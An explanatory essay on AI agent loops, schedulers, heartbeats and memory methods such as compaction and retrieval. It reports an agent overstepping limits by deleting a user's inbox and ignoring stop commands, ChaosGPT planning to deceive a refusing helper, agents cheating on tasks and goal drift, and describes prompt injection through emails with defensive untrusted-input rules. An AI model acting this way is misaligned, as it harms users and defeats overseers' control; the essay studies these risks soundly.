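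Vice's *Someone Asked an Autonomous AI to ‘Destroy Humanity’* (2023) reports that ChaosGPT then searched Google for the most destructive weapons and found an article about the Tsar Bomba, a nuclear device that the Soviet Union tested in 1961. It started a helper agent on GPT-3.5 to do more research, but the helper replied that it was focused only on peace. ChaosGPT wrote a plan to deceive the helper into ignoring its instructions. The plan failed, and ChaosGPT went back to searching Google. When Vice published its article, ChaosGPT's only effect on the world had been two tweets from an account with 19 followers.

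A person wrote these goals and the model produced text and searches to match, so the episode is not evidence that a model will develop such goals on its own. It does show that a loop can continue after one model refuses, because the main agent treated the helper's refusal as another result to work around.

The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #2* said that ChaosGPT lacked both the intelligence and the means to operate dangerous weapons, but warned that it would take only one person to give a more capable system the same instruction. That seems right, since ChaosGPT appeared within about a week of Auto-GPT's release. thezvi was more hopeful, arguing that if people are going to turn models into agents anyway, it is better to start while the models are weak, so that problems show up gradually.

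### Why the early programs failed

Understanding AI's *Reinforcement learning, explained with a minimum of math and jargon* (2025) reports that most people had given up on both programs by the end of 2023, and attributes the failure to the models. GPT-4 could usually write a reasonable list and sometimes complete a few items, but small early mistakes threw it off course. Developers had trained it mainly to imitate human text, which rarely covered the situations its mistakes created, so one mistake made another more likely. During 2024, AI companies put more of their computing power into reinforcement learning, in which a model tries a problem and is rewarded for success.

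The best evidence for this explanation comes from StackBlitz, the company behind Bolt.new, which builds apps from a prompt. StackBlitz tried to make such a product in early 2024 but found that the models' code wasn't accurate enough. In mid-2024 its developers tested a new generation of models and decided they could build the same product after all. The company's chief executive credits the models, though StackBlitz had probably also learned something about harnesses from its first attempt.

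Some of the faults were in the code, so better models can't be the whole explanation. For each task, LangChain's version of BabyAGI gave the model the names of earlier tasks but not their results, and it prompted the model for more tasks after every step. These faults would hinder even a much stronger model, though it might cope better.

In April 2023, thezvi expected developers to fix the loops easily, and they have fixed the simplest kind. *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (Fan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a harness that counts identical tool calls in a row and inserts a reminder when there are too many. An agent that rewords its search each time would still get past this check.

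The third explanation is that nothing outside the model checked its work. Nothing compared BabyAGI's temperatures with real measurements, and no real user read the Windows tutorial. Coding agents have an advantage because they can check their work against test results and error messages. *Code as Agent Harness* (2026), a survey of such systems, also covers methods that revise code in response to static analysis, which examines a program without running it. Fan and colleagues' harness runs a check after every edit to a Python file and immediately reports errors such as undefined names.

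Auto-GPT could also run Python and write tests, so it had some such checks, but they did not help with growing a Twitter account or increasing net worth. In *Auto-GPT for Online Decision Making*, Yang, Yue and He (2023) tried another source of outside information by giving Auto-GPT-style agents extra opinions from models trained by imitation or on labelled examples. This significantly improved results in the WebShop store and the ALFWorld household game.

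### Task lists that work

Coding agents still write task lists, but now the user often sees the list before work starts. In *PARC* (2025), a coding agent for long projects, a planner draws up the tasks with the user, and other agents start on them only after the user approves the plan. These agents assess their own work as they go.

In Fan and colleagues' agent, the model that does the work also writes the task list, so there is no separate planner. The model can change the list with a tool call whenever it needs to, but no rule forces it to add tasks. The harness includes the current list in every prompt, along with the history of the agent's actions and their results. BabyAGI's prompts included at most the latest result.

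The researchers tested the list's contribution by removing it, along with all instructions about planning. They used three sizes of Nvidia's Nemotron-3 and one Mistral model, on real software bugs and command-line tasks. For the weaker models, the list kept runs going long enough to attempt an edit, so they succeeded more often but at a higher cost. The stronger models succeeded about as often without the list, but with it they did less needless checking after an edit, which made their runs cheaper.

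That makes it hard to credit task lists for the success of today's coding agents, or to blame the idea of a task list for what went wrong in 2023. But the experiment covers only programming and command-line work, and the harness kept its error checks and loop detection throughout. So it doesn't show how the same models would perform with a list and no checks, which is roughly what BabyAGI's users had.

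## Loops started by a clock or an event

BabyAGI and Auto-GPT wrote their own tasks, but a person still had to start every run. A scheduler starts runs automatically. It stores a prompt with a time and sends the prompt to the model at that time. Cron, the scheduler on Unix computers, has started programs at set times since the 1970s. Many agents still use its notation, in which `0 9 * * *` means 9 a.m. every day.

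In January 2025 OpenAI added Tasks to ChatGPT, which lets users schedule actions. *You can now schedule ChatGPT to perform actions in the future* (Dyos, 2025) gives two examples: a daily reminder to practise the guitar and an overview of the financial news when the market closes. A phone alarm could handle the first. The second resembles the morning news program described earlier, but the user can set it up with one sentence.

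Willison (2025), in *ChatGPT reveals the system prompt for ChatGPT Tasks*, got ChatGPT to print its instructions for the feature. According to those instructions, ChatGPT writes the stored prompt itself, summarizing the user's request "as if it were a message from the user to you". If a user types "Remind me to write the tests in five minutes", ChatGPT might store "Tell me to write the tests" and a delay of five minutes. Five minutes later, the model receives that prompt, which an earlier call wrote in the user's voice. If the user asks to be notified only when something happens, ChatGPT also chooses how often to check for it.

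A monitoring task in ChatGPT can use information from its previous runs and stop when it meets a set condition, according to OpenAI's *Scheduled tasks in ChatGPT*. Other tasks start when an email or Slack message arrives or something changes on GitHub. AI Toolbox's *ChatGPT Tasks* dates the monitoring tasks to June 2026 and the event-triggered ones to August.

Coding agents gained schedulers too. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, got a `/loop` command on 7 March 2026, according to VibeCodeHQ's *Claude Code's /loop Command*. A user can type `/loop 5m` followed by a request to check whether a new version of a website is live, and Claude Code sends that request every five minutes while the session stays open. Anthropic also runs scheduled tasks on its own servers, at most once an hour, which continue when the user's laptop is closed.

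### One heartbeat in OpenClaw

OpenClaw is a free AI agent program that the Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger first released in November 2025, under another name. It runs on the user's computer, calls a model such as Claude or GPT, and communicates with the user through messaging apps. It popularized the heartbeat, a prompt sent at regular intervals so that the agent can check whether anything needs doing.

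In the original design, the user could keep a short checklist in a file called HEARTBEAT.md. OpenClaw's example has three items: scan the inboxes for anything urgent, check in with the user during the day if nothing else is pending, and write down what is missing if a task is blocked.

When the timer fires, the harness first checks whether to call the model. It skips the heartbeat outside the hours the user has set, when the agent is busy, or when the checklist is empty. If the checklist file is missing, the heartbeat still runs and the model decides what to do. The harness then sends a fixed prompt with instructions to follow the checklist strictly and not to "infer or repeat old tasks from prior chats". The model reads the file, looks through the inbox, and either writes an alert or replies HEARTBEAT_OK. The harness discards a HEARTBEAT_OK reply, so the user sees nothing.

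The harness also discards a reply that starts or ends with HEARTBEAT_OK and contains no more than 300 characters of other text. If the model wrote "The landlord needs an answer by noon. HEARTBEAT_OK", the user would not receive the warning. OpenClaw instructed models to leave the marker out of alerts, so delivery of a short warning depended on the model following that rule.

The default interval was 30 minutes, or an hour for some users with Anthropic logins. Half-hourly heartbeats make 48 runs a day, and more than 48 model calls, since a run that opens a file and searches an inbox needs several. OpenClaw estimated that sending the full conversation took about 100,000 tokens per run, compared with 2,000 to 5,000 in a fresh session:

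```
48 × 100,000          = 4,800,000 tokens a day
48 × 2,000 to 5,000   = 96,000 to 240,000 tokens a day
```

On a quiet day, nearly all of that pays for replies that nobody reads.

OpenClaw has since retired the separate heartbeat system. OpenClaw's *Heartbeat migration* explains that each heartbeat is now an ordinary scheduled job with its own prompt, model and history. A new installation sets up one such job, called Proactive check, which normally runs every 30 minutes in the agent's main conversation once the agent is idle. A private note attached to the job replaces the checklist file, and NO_REPLY replaces HEARTBEAT_OK. Unlike the old system, ordinary jobs don't suppress duplicate alerts, so a user may now get the same alert twice.

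### The same conversation or a fresh one

Nous Research's Hermes Agent offers both a heartbeat inside the current conversation and scheduled jobs that each start a new one. In the example in the company's *Session Heartbeats (/heartbeat)*, a programmer is waiting for 37 automated checks on a proposed code change to finish. The programmer sets a heartbeat and keeps working in the same conversation. Fifteen minutes later, Hermes reports that 14 checks are complete.

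A heartbeat can rely on what the user and the agent have already discussed, but in a fresh conversation the prompt has to explain everything, including where the checks are and what counts as news.

| | Heartbeat in an ongoing conversation | Scheduled job in a fresh one |
|---|---|---|
| What the model reads | The history and the recurring prompt | The stored prompt and any files the harness adds |
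| Cost of a quiet run | Rises as the conversation grows | Stays about the same |
| Number allowed in Hermes | One per conversation | Unlimited |
| Likely mistake | Taking up an old task again | Missing a decision made since the user wrote the prompt |

Suppose a user tells the agent at noon on Tuesday to leave the billing code alone. The 12:30 heartbeat has that instruction in its history, but a job that the user wrote on Monday doesn't, so it may well change the billing code on Tuesday night.

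OpenClaw's *Automation payloads* describes two compromises. One kind of job runs separately but reads the last part of the conversation in which the user created it, and posts only its final answer there. Another uses a named conversation that continues from run to run, which could keep the morning news program from repeating stories.

In a fresh run, the model also has nobody to answer its questions, so OpenClaw instructs it to deliver finished work, not a plan or a request for more details. A similar instruction in Auto-GPT annoyed a reviewer who was at the keyboard, but it makes more sense when the user is away.

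### Waiting for an event

Ordinary code can often check whether anything has happened, which avoids wasting a model call every few minutes when nothing has. OpenClaw's *Automation schedules* describes a condition watcher, in which a short script checks something as often as every 30 seconds, compares it with what it saved last time, and calls the model only if something has changed. If nothing changes, the script can run 2,880 checks a day without calling the model.

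The script has to compare enough detail to detect relevant changes. OpenClaw's example monitors the automated checks on a code change and saves each check's identity and status. If it saved only "failed", it would miss a second failure with a different cause.

Another program can start a model when an event occurs, so the model doesn't have to keep checking for it. For example, Anthropic lets a company's monitoring software start a Claude task when errors on a website pass a threshold. The software can also send the text of the alert, which becomes part of Claude's prompt. Claude then looks for the cause in recent changes and proposes a fix for an engineer to review.

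### An agent that schedules itself

The model can also choose when to run again. If the user runs `/loop` without an interval, then after each run Claude picks a delay between one minute and one hour and states its reason. In Anthropic's example, it waits briefly while a build is finishing and longer when nothing is pending. Claude can also end the loop. If it neither ends the loop nor sets a new time, Claude Code runs it once more about 20 minutes later, and ends the loop if Claude again sets no time.

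In Claude Code, the model's output controls when the next run starts and when the loop ends, within a range of about 24 to 1,440 runs a day. Claude Code deletes recurring tasks after seven days, so even a loop that always used the shortest delay would stop after roughly 10,000 runs. In OpenClaw, the agent similarly proposes when to check next, and the harness moves any time outside the set limits to the nearest limit.

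An agent that can edit its checklist has a different kind of control, because the checklist is part of every later prompt. OpenClaw suggested that users could tell the agent to replace a stale checklist. This saves the user some upkeep, since the agent can cross off finished items, but one mistake can affect every run that follows. If the agent misreads an email and deletes "watch for the landlord's reply", the user will get no report from later heartbeats, just as if the landlord hadn't replied.

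BabyAGI's model rewrote its task list too, but that list ended with the run. A checklist on disk survives restarts.

OpenClaw's current design limits what such changes can affect. During a run, the agent can edit the note attached to its own job but gains no access to the others. An agent can also create jobs, but OpenClaw gives each new job only the tools that the agent had when it created the job, and the agent can't add more later. Otherwise, an agent without permission to send email could schedule a run with that permission.

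### Four kinds of loop

The Claude Code team sorts loops by what the user stops doing. Anthropic's *Loop engineering* lists four kinds:

| Kind | What the user hands over | What starts it | What ends it | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turn-based | The check | The user's prompt | Claude judges that it has finished or needs more information | Add a "like" button, then click it in a browser and compare screenshots |
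| Goal-based | The stop condition | The user's prompt | The goal, or a maximum number of turns | Raise a web page's quality score to 90, in at most five tries |
| Time-based | The trigger | An interval | The user cancels it, or the work is complete | Every five minutes, answer reviewers' comments on a code change |
| Proactive | The prompt | An event or a schedule | Each task ends at its goal; the routine runs until someone switches it off | Every hour, find new bug reports in a chat channel, fix the bugs and reply |

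In a turn-based loop, the user writes every prompt but puts the steps for testing the result in a file for Claude to follow. In a goal-based loop, a second model checks whether the goal has been met whenever Claude tries to stop.

In the last kind, the user hands over "the prompt" only in a loose sense. Somebody still writes the standing instruction about bug reports, but the user no longer writes a prompt for each bug. The kinds also overlap. The hourly example combines a timer with a goal and adds several agents that try different fixes. The table still works well as a guide to what a person still has to do.

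### "Loop engineering" and its critics

On 7 June 2026 Steinberger, who had announced in February that he was joining OpenAI, wrote on X that developers should stop prompting coding agents: "You should be designing loops that prompt your agents." The post drew 6.5 million views within days, according to Machine Learning Mastery. Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, similarly said, "My job is to write loops." Both men worked for companies that sell tokens, which is a possible source of bias but doesn't make them wrong.

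Osmani (2026), in *Loop Engineering*, named the practice and described a loop that runs every morning. An agent reads the previous day's test failures, open bug reports and recent changes, and writes its findings to a file. For each finding worth pursuing, one subagent drafts a fix in a separate copy of the project and another reviews it. The loop submits the fixes that pass and leaves the rest for Osmani. The file also records what the agents tried, so the next morning's run can continue from there.

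Slashdot's *Forget Prompt Engineering* (2026) quotes an example from Steinberger, who tells Codex to maintain his projects, wake up every five minutes (288 times a day) and pass work to other conversations.

Some critics thought the idea was less new than the excitement suggested. Claire Vo, who hosts a programme about using AI, told people it only meant they didn't have to type each prompt with "human fingers". AlphaSignal's *Most Developers Do Not Need Agent Loops Yet* points out that developers had documented the patterns in 2024, and argues that loops are worthwhile only under certain conditions, the first being that the task repeats. The parts are old, as cron and BabyAGI show. But Osmani argues that a year earlier each developer had to write and maintain such a loop, whereas Codex and Claude Code now supplied the pieces.

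Osmani was sceptical too, warning about cost and about developers who stop understanding their own programs. Mitra warned that a badly designed loop is an expensive way to be "confidently incorrect at scale".

Ronacher (2026), in *The Coming Loop*, makes the most detailed criticism. When a program stores damaged data, the right fix is often to make such data impossible to write. In Ronacher's experience, models instead add code to handle each damaged case. A loop repeats this, so the program becomes harder to understand while it appears to become sturdier. Ronacher found the code from long unattended runs worse than what people and models had produced together the previous autumn. This is one experienced programmer's judgement, unsupported by measurements.

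Ronacher has had good results with loops that translate a program into another programming language, run speed experiments or search for security holes. Most advice on loops emphasises a goal that software can check, but Ronacher thinks it matters more whether people will have to work with the code afterwards. The two views are largely compatible, because software can test whether a translated program behaves like the original but not whether a colleague will understand it next year.

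Ronacher nevertheless expects loops to win, partly because attackers and security researchers will run them against everyone's software. Maintainers will then need loops just to sort the incoming reports.

### What goes wrong when nobody is watching

A scheduled job can continue after it is no longer needed. For example, a job that repairs a project's release version every night will keep running after the release unless someone remembers to stop it. Anthropic therefore limits loops in Claude Code to seven days, although this also ends loops that people still need. Its cloud tasks can run until someone turns them off. OpenClaw's *Standing orders* describes instructions that grant an agent "permanent operating authority", for example over a weekly report. OpenAI says that connecting a financial account to ChatGPT can automatically create a weekly finances task, so users may have jobs they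 didn't set up themselves.

Runs can also overlap. If a job starts every five minutes and one run takes twelve, two more come due before it ends. Claude Code and Hermes wait until the current work is finished and then run the prompt only once. OpenClaw can make a job wait until the whole agent is idle, but on a busy agent the job may never run.

These rules don't help when every event gets its own conversation. Anthropic starts two sessions if someone updates the same code change twice, and those sessions may fix the same bug in different ways. Osmani gives each agent its own copy of the project, which keeps the agents from overwriting each other's files, but someone still has to choose between the fixes.

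Retrying a failed run carries a similar risk, because the run may have sent a message before it failed. For this reason, OpenClaw doesn't retry runs started by a stream of events. But its condition watchers can fire again after a failed run, so the user has to prepare for duplicates.

Spending can rise without anyone noticing. NineTwoThree's *The Slot Machine That Codes* (2026) describes a loop of Claude Code subagents that used four million tokens in five minutes, nearly as much as a full day of the heartbeats calculated above. A timer didn't start that loop, but an unattended job can start the same kind at night. The usual protection is a limit on the number of runs. Nous Research's *Recurring Loops (/loop)* gives a default limit of 100, and ChatGPT allows 720 event-triggered runs a day. Since one run can use a few thousand tokens or several million, a limit on tokens or money would protect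 the user better.

A job can also fail without alerting anyone. Anthropic marks a cloud run as "Succeeded" if the session ended without a reported error, even if the network blocked Claude's requests and Claude did none of the work. The explanation is only in the transcript. OpenClaw warns of the same problem with a watcher that goes silent when its own check breaks. Users who have learned that silence means all is well won't know to investigate.

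The most serious risk comes from text that strangers write. In a prompt injection attack, someone hides instructions in an email or a web page, hoping the model will follow them. A user who is present may notice the agent doing something odd. But if a task starts on every new email, anyone who knows the address can trigger a run and put text into the model's context while the user is asleep. Posts by other agents, such as those on Moltbook, a social network for agents, carry the same risk.

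Anthropic labels text that arrives with an outside request as untrusted and tells Claude not to follow instructions in it unless the saved prompt allows that. The saved prompt counts as an assignment from the user, but not as consent to particular actions during the run. These rules are sensible, but the label is only more text for the model to read.

Restricting the tools is more dependable. OpenClaw's *Automations* recommends a restricted agent for reading Gmail, and an agent that can't send email can't forward the inbox to a stranger, whatever instructions a message contains. Anthropic's cloud tasks, by contrast, can by default read from and write to every service the user has connected, unless the user removes some. A second model blocks actions it classifies as unsafe, and after repeated blocks the run waits for a person. ChatGPT may also pause a task before it sends a message, so a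 task that runs overnight may have to wait until the user wakes up.

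## What is carried from one call to the next

Each call in a long run, like each start of a scheduled job, requires a choice about how much of the past to put into the prompt. The harness can send the whole history, replace it with a summary, search a store for pieces relevant to the current situation, or start again with an empty context and have the model read files from the previous run.

| | Whole history | Compaction | Retrieval | Restart with files |
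|---|---|---|---|---|
| What goes into the next prompt | Every message and tool result so far | A summary, sometimes with the latest messages | The stored pieces that score highest | The same starting prompt and the files it names |
| What it leaves out | Nothing, until the window is full | Whatever the summary omits | Pieces with low scores, though they stay in the store | Anything the last run didn't write down |
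| What it costs | Rereading, which grows with the square of the run's length | An extra call for each summary, and the cached text | Scoring and searching the store | Reading the same files at every start |

Many agents mix these. OpenClaw, for instance, summarises long conversations but also keeps instructions in files.

### Keeping the whole history

A window of a million tokens may leave room to keep everything from earlier calls. Chroma's *Context Rot* (2025) tested whether models use a long prompt as reliably as a short one. Chroma works on retrieval software, so it had an interest in the answer, but the design was fair. The researchers hid one sentence among essays or research papers and asked 18 models a question about it. They kept the question and the sentence fixed and changed only the amount of other text.

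One question was about the best writing advice the narrator had received from a college classmate, and the hidden sentence gave the answer, which was to write every week. Accuracy fell as the surrounding text grew, and fell faster when the hidden sentence was less similar to the question. The sentence's position made no notable difference. Adding a near miss, such as a professor's advice to write every day, lowered accuracy further, and adding four lowered it more than adding one. Claude models tended to answer that they couldn't find the advice, while GPT models more often gave a confident wrong answer.

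An agent's history probably contains many passages that are closely related to its current question but give the wrong answer. For example, if the agent has edited a file ten times and needs to know what a function in it does now, the history may include several outdated versions of that function.

*Slipstream* (2026) cites drops in accuracy of 13.9% to 85% as prompts grow, even when they still contain all the relevant information. The models in Chroma's study are now old, though, and the compaction experiments below suggest that some newer ones handle several hundred thousand tokens without obvious trouble.

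### Goal drift

A history also records how the agent has been behaving, and the model may continue that behaviour against its instructions. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, studied this "goal drift" in a stock-trading simulation. The system prompt told the model to manage a fund either for maximum profit or for minimum carbon emissions. News and emails then pushed it towards the other goal without ever ordering it to switch. The drift score compares two runs:

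```
drift = share of budget invested in line with the goal, without pressure
      − share invested in line with the goal, with pressure
```

If the shares are 80% and 60%, drift is 0.2. When the prompt only stated that the goal was profit, four models from 2024 had drift scores between 0.51 and 0.93. Drift fell significantly when the prompt also called profit the "one and only goal" and told the models to ignore emissions.

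The models had more trouble switching goals in another version, where the prompt told them to pursue profit for a while and then return to cutting emissions. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 simulated quarters of pursuing profit. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never bought the wrong stocks in 240 runs, but in the hardest conditions it was slightly slow to sell the ones it already held.

To find the cause of the drift, Arike and colleagues replaced the profit phase with one message of the same length that repeated a single token. Most of the drift disappeared, so distance from the instructions couldn't explain much of it. When they instead replaced the agent's earlier replies with nonsense, drift rose with the number of nonsense replies. This suggests that models copy the pattern of their own past actions, but most of the correlations behind this explanation were not statistically significant,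 and the researchers call the evidence only suggestive.

Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the simulation with newer models. GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and several others showed practically no drift over 30 steps of pressure. But the researchers also had these models take over a run in which GPT-4o mini had already drifted for 30 steps. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash mostly kept drifting. Across the trading experiments, only GPT-5.1 consistently resisted drift. In the version where the goal changed, several models put new money into the right stocks but kept the wrong ones, even though the prompt required them to use the whole budget.

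Someone who switches to a better model halfway through a run may therefore pass on the weaker model's habits along with its results. Keeping less of the history should help, but it creates other problems.

### Compaction

Developers compact a history because it no longer fits or because it fits but is making the model less accurate. *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) calls the second a softer pressure, which leads agents to compact before they reach the limit. The procedure is short:

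```
if length(history) ≥ α × context window:
    history = model(summarise, history)
```

*Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) reports that harnesses usually set the compaction threshold α at 0.90 to 0.95. *Slipstream* describes systems that compact much earlier.

Summarizing the history can greatly reduce how much a model reads. In a run of 1,000 steps that each add 1,000 tokens, a model that rereads the whole history at every step reads about 500 million tokens in total. If, whenever the history reaches 100,000 tokens, the harness replaces it with a 5,000-token summary, the total falls to about 53 million, including the ten calls that write the summaries.

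*Wait...what was I doing?* (2026) describes a summary as a prediction of what the session will need later. Some harnesses avoid this prediction with a fixed rule, such as keeping the user's messages and shortening old tool results. Such a rule needs no model call, but it treats every session alike.

Salle and colleagues compared five methods within one coding harness. The default had the model summarise its own work. The others varied this by deleting old tool outputs along the way, saving the full history to a file the model could consult, removing the model's reasoning before the summary, or having a smaller model write it. The tasks included reproducing the results of research papers and rebuilding a program from its documentation and a copy the agent could run but not read.

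No method beat the default. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which both have context windows of about a million tokens, scored about the same whether the harness compacted at 160,000 tokens or at 380,000. At the lower threshold, the GPT models compacted 15 to 28 times per run. The older GPT-5.3-Codex scored 0.38 on the research papers at 160,000 tokens, compared with about 0.60 at 260,000 and above. When Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, wrote the summaries, GPT-5.4's score fell from 0.59 to 0.43, while Opus 4.6's stayed within the margin of error. Saving the full history to a file didn't help any model and may have hurt GPT-5.3-Codex.

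Despite the good scores, the summaries lost some of the task's rules. The program-building task had three: don't copy the original, don't use the internet, and write an original implementation. On average, the first summary was missing 0.92 of them, the tenth 1.93 and the thirtieth 2.65, even though the summary prompt explicitly asked for constraints that should persist. Once a rule is missing from one summary, the next summary has nothing to copy it from.

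GPT-5.3-Codex dropped an average of 2.73 rules per summary, while Opus 4.6 dropped 0.51. The lost rules don't explain why some agents began to cheat, because the cheating started before the first summary.

Salle and colleagues think the scores held up because the agent's work was on disk, where the model could reread it. The rules existed only in the conversation. The same pattern appeared in 44 real coding sessions, in which users gave 269 instructions. The next summary kept 81% of the instructions. It lost 6.2% of those about what to build, but 35.9% of those about how to work and 36.8% of those about what to leave alone.

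### The deleted email

Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta, described such a loss in February 2026. She wrote that she had asked her OpenClaw agent to check an inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, adding "don't action until I tell you to" (posts reproduced in Willison, 2026). This had worked on what she called her toy inbox, which she had used for weeks (Goldman, 2026), but her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction. "During the compaction, it lost my original instruction", she wrote.

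The agent then began deleting emails. Screenshots show Yue writing "Do not do that" at 6:01 p.m., "Stop don't do anything" a minute later and "STOP OPENCLAW" at 6:03, while the agent continued to run commands. She couldn't stop it from her phone, so she ran to the computer. TechBriefly (2026) reports that the agent deleted more than 200 emails, whereas Goldman reports that it deleted the entire inbox. One command in the screenshots targeted everything older than 15 February that wasn't on a list of emails to keep.

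Yue's account establishes what she told the agent and that she blamed compaction, but not the whole cause. Before the incident, she had deleted every instruction to "be proactive" that she could find in the agent's files. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* quotes her as saying she might have missed one and hadn't figured that part out. An instruction lost in compaction also can't explain why the agent carried on after she sent new ones.

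Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, tested the explanation by staging a similar inbox. They used the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, compacted the context at 100,000 tokens, and then sent a message such as "continue" that didn't authorise any deletion. In 100 sessions, the agent never deleted an email before compaction, but it did so afterwards in 30.

The summary dropped the instruction in 75 of the 100 sessions, and the agent deleted email in 28 of those, or 37%. It did so in only 2 of the 25 sessions where the instruction survived. That makes Yue's explanation quite plausible, although her agent may have run on a different model. Restating the instruction after compaction cut the number of sessions with deletions from 30 to 13. The remaining deletions may stem from how the summary described the job. In one session, the summary turned a request for suggestions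 into a task of deleting promotional email and spam.

Wang and colleagues also planted 15 different instructions in long histories. On average, the summaries kept 17% of them, compared with 81% in the coding sessions of Salle and colleagues. The gap isn't surprising, because Wang and colleagues used mostly smaller open-weight models and built many of their histories by joining unrelated conversations, so the planted instruction had little to do with what followed. A programmer using a leading model would probably see a rate closer to 81%.

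In their remedy, a separate step extracts the user's standing instructions, and the harness attaches them to the summary word for word or nearly so. This kept over 90% of the instructions. After the deletions, Yue's agent similarly wrote a rule into its memory requiring approval before any bulk operation on email.

### Retrieving pieces from a store

Retrieval keeps the full record outside the prompt and brings back only a few pieces at a time. Park, Morris and colleagues (2023), in *Generative Agents*, used it for 25 characters in a simulated town called Smallville, all running on GPT-3.5. Each character has a memory stream, which is a list of short sentences with times, such as "The refrigerator is empty". Before the character acts, software scores every memory:

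```
score = recency + importance + relevance
```

Recency starts at 1, and the software multiplies it by 0.995 for each simulated hour since it last retrieved the memory. Importance is a number from 1 to 10 that the model assigns when it first records the event. In the paper's examples, cleaning a room gets 2 and asking a crush out on a date gets 8. For relevance, the software converts the memory and the current situation into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and measures how closely the two lists point in the same direction. It then rescales each of the three scores so that the lowest value becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1.

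Suppose a customer asks Isabella, who works at the café, about Valentine's Day, and she has only three memories. The raw values below are invented, with the rescaled ones in brackets:

| Memory | Hours since last retrieved | Recency | Importance | Relevance | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The refrigerator is empty | 1 | 0.995 (1.00) | 2 (0.00) | 0.20 (0.00) | 1.00 |
| Maria is studying for a chemistry test | 10 | 0.951 (0.67) | 3 (0.25) | 0.40 (0.33) | 1.26 |
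| Isabella and Maria planned a party | 30 | 0.860 (0.00) | 6 (1.00) | 0.80 (1.00) | 2.00 |

The memory of the party ranks first although it is the oldest. The software adds memories to the prompt from the highest score down until the window is full, so if only one fit, Isabella would talk about the party.

Without rescaling, recency would hardly affect the order of the memories, because a memory's raw recency is still 0.79 after two days. Retrieving a memory resets its recency, which makes it more likely to be retrieved again.

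Retrieval finds events but doesn't draw conclusions from them. When Park and colleagues asked Klaus, a student, whom he would like to spend an hour with, he chose Wolfgang, a dormitory neighbour he often passed but hardly knew. The researchers therefore added a step called reflection. Whenever the importance scores of recent events added up to more than 150, which happened two or three times a day, the model read the latest 100 memories and wrote three questions about them. The software retrieved memories for each question, and the model wrote conclusions that cited them. The software then added the conclusions to the stream. Once Klaus had the conclusion that he and Maria both cared about research, he chose Maria.

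### Two days in Smallville

Park and colleagues ran the town for two simulated days. At the start, they gave Isabella the intention to hold a Valentine's Day party and gave Maria a crush on Klaus. Isabella invited customers, Maria helped decorate the café and asked Klaus to come, and five of the twelve characters who had heard about the party turned up. Of the other seven, three cited conflicts, and four said they were interested but had made no plan to go. News that a character named Sam was running for mayor spread from Sam to seven others. Of the 300 possible pairs of characters, the share who knew each other rose from 16.7% to 74%.

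To test the memory itself, the researchers interviewed the characters and had 100 people rank the answers by how believable they were. They converted the rankings into ratings like those in chess:

| Who answered | Rating |
|---|---|
| Character with observations, plans and reflections | 29.89 |
| Character without reflections | 26.88 |
| Character with observations only | 25.64 |
| Hired person writing in the character's voice | 22.95 |
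| Character without any of these memories | 21.21 |

Every part of the memory helped. Park and colleagues meant the hired writers to set a basic standard, not an expert one, so the comparison with people is less impressive than it looks.

Believable answers could also be wrong. Tom remembered that he planned to discuss the election with Isabella at the party but wasn't sure there was a party, because the software had retrieved one memory without the other. Yuriko said that her neighbour Adam Smith had written *Wealth of Nations*, a detail that came from the model's training. Isabella rarely refused other characters' ideas for the party, and by the end she said she was interested in English literature, which hadn't been one of her interests at the start.

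The simulation cost thousands of dollars and took several days to run, but *Beyond Memory Leaderboards* (2026) reports that most memories of this kind still use Park and colleagues' score.

MemGPT, also from 2023, gives the model more control over its memory. It treats the context window like a computer's working memory and outside storage like a disk, and the model moves text between them with tool calls. Voyager, a Minecraft-playing agent from the same year, stores programs. When GPT-4 writes working code for a task such as fighting a zombie, the harness saves the code with a description and retrieves it for similar tasks. Xiao found this kind of reuse missing in Auto-GPT.

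### Starting over with files

The fourth method discards the conversation on purpose. Huntley, in *Ralph Wiggum as a "software engineer"*, gives the whole program in one line:

```
while :; do cat PROMPT.md | claude-code ; done
```

The loop sends the text of PROMPT.md to Claude Code, waits for the run to end, and sends the same text again, indefinitely. Huntley, a software developer, named it after Ralph Wiggum, the dim but cheerful boy in *The Simpsons*. Future AGI dates his post about it to 14 July 2025, the day Chroma published its study.

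Huntley used the loop to build a new programming language called CURSED. The prompt tells the model to read the specifications and a prioritised list of missing work called fix_plan.md, choose the most important item, and search the existing code before changing anything. The model then writes the code, tests it, updates the list and saves the result in Git, which records every version of a project. Another file, AGENT.md, holds instructions for building and running the program, and the model adds to it when it finds a better command. Huntley also has the model write down why each test exists, because later runs won't have that reasoning in their context.

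Huntley insists on one item per run, although he allows more once a project is going well. His latest prompt specifies ten. He puts the usable context at about 170,000 tokens and says that results get worse as it fills up. A fresh run avoids this but has to reread the specifications, which he admits is wasteful. If the files take 20,000 tokens, a hundred runs use two million to read them.

Every run receives the full text of a rule in PROMPT.md, so the loop can't lose it the way Yue's agent lost her rule. Mistakes in the files also carry over to every run. One of Huntley's specifications defined the same keyword in two contradictory ways, and he noticed only after a month. A fresh run can also search the code, miss a function that already exists and write it a second time. Some mornings Huntley found that the program no longer compiled, and he had to choose between restoring an earlier version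 and writing prompts to fix it. Several times, he deleted the task list and had the model write a new one.

He expects the method to get a new project about 90% finished and says he wouldn't use it on existing code. This is an enthusiast's report on his own project and doesn't compare the method with others, though it includes an unusual number of his failures.

Anthropic later offered the technique as a plugin for Claude Code. According to Anthropic's *Ralph Loop*, the plugin intercepts the end of a session and sends the prompt again. Huntley's post links to a video on why the plugin "isn't it". The objection is probably that the session never ends, so its history stays and each repetition no longer starts clean.

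Anthropic's *Effective harnesses for long-running agents* (2025) recommends a more orderly version. It compares the problem to a software project whose engineers work in shifts and arrive with no memory of the previous shift. The first run therefore prepares the project for later runs. It leaves them a list of features marked as passing or failing their tests, a progress file, a Git repository and a setup script (AI Engineer, 2026). The feature list is in JSON, a strict data format, because Anthropic's models were less likely to overwrite it in that format.

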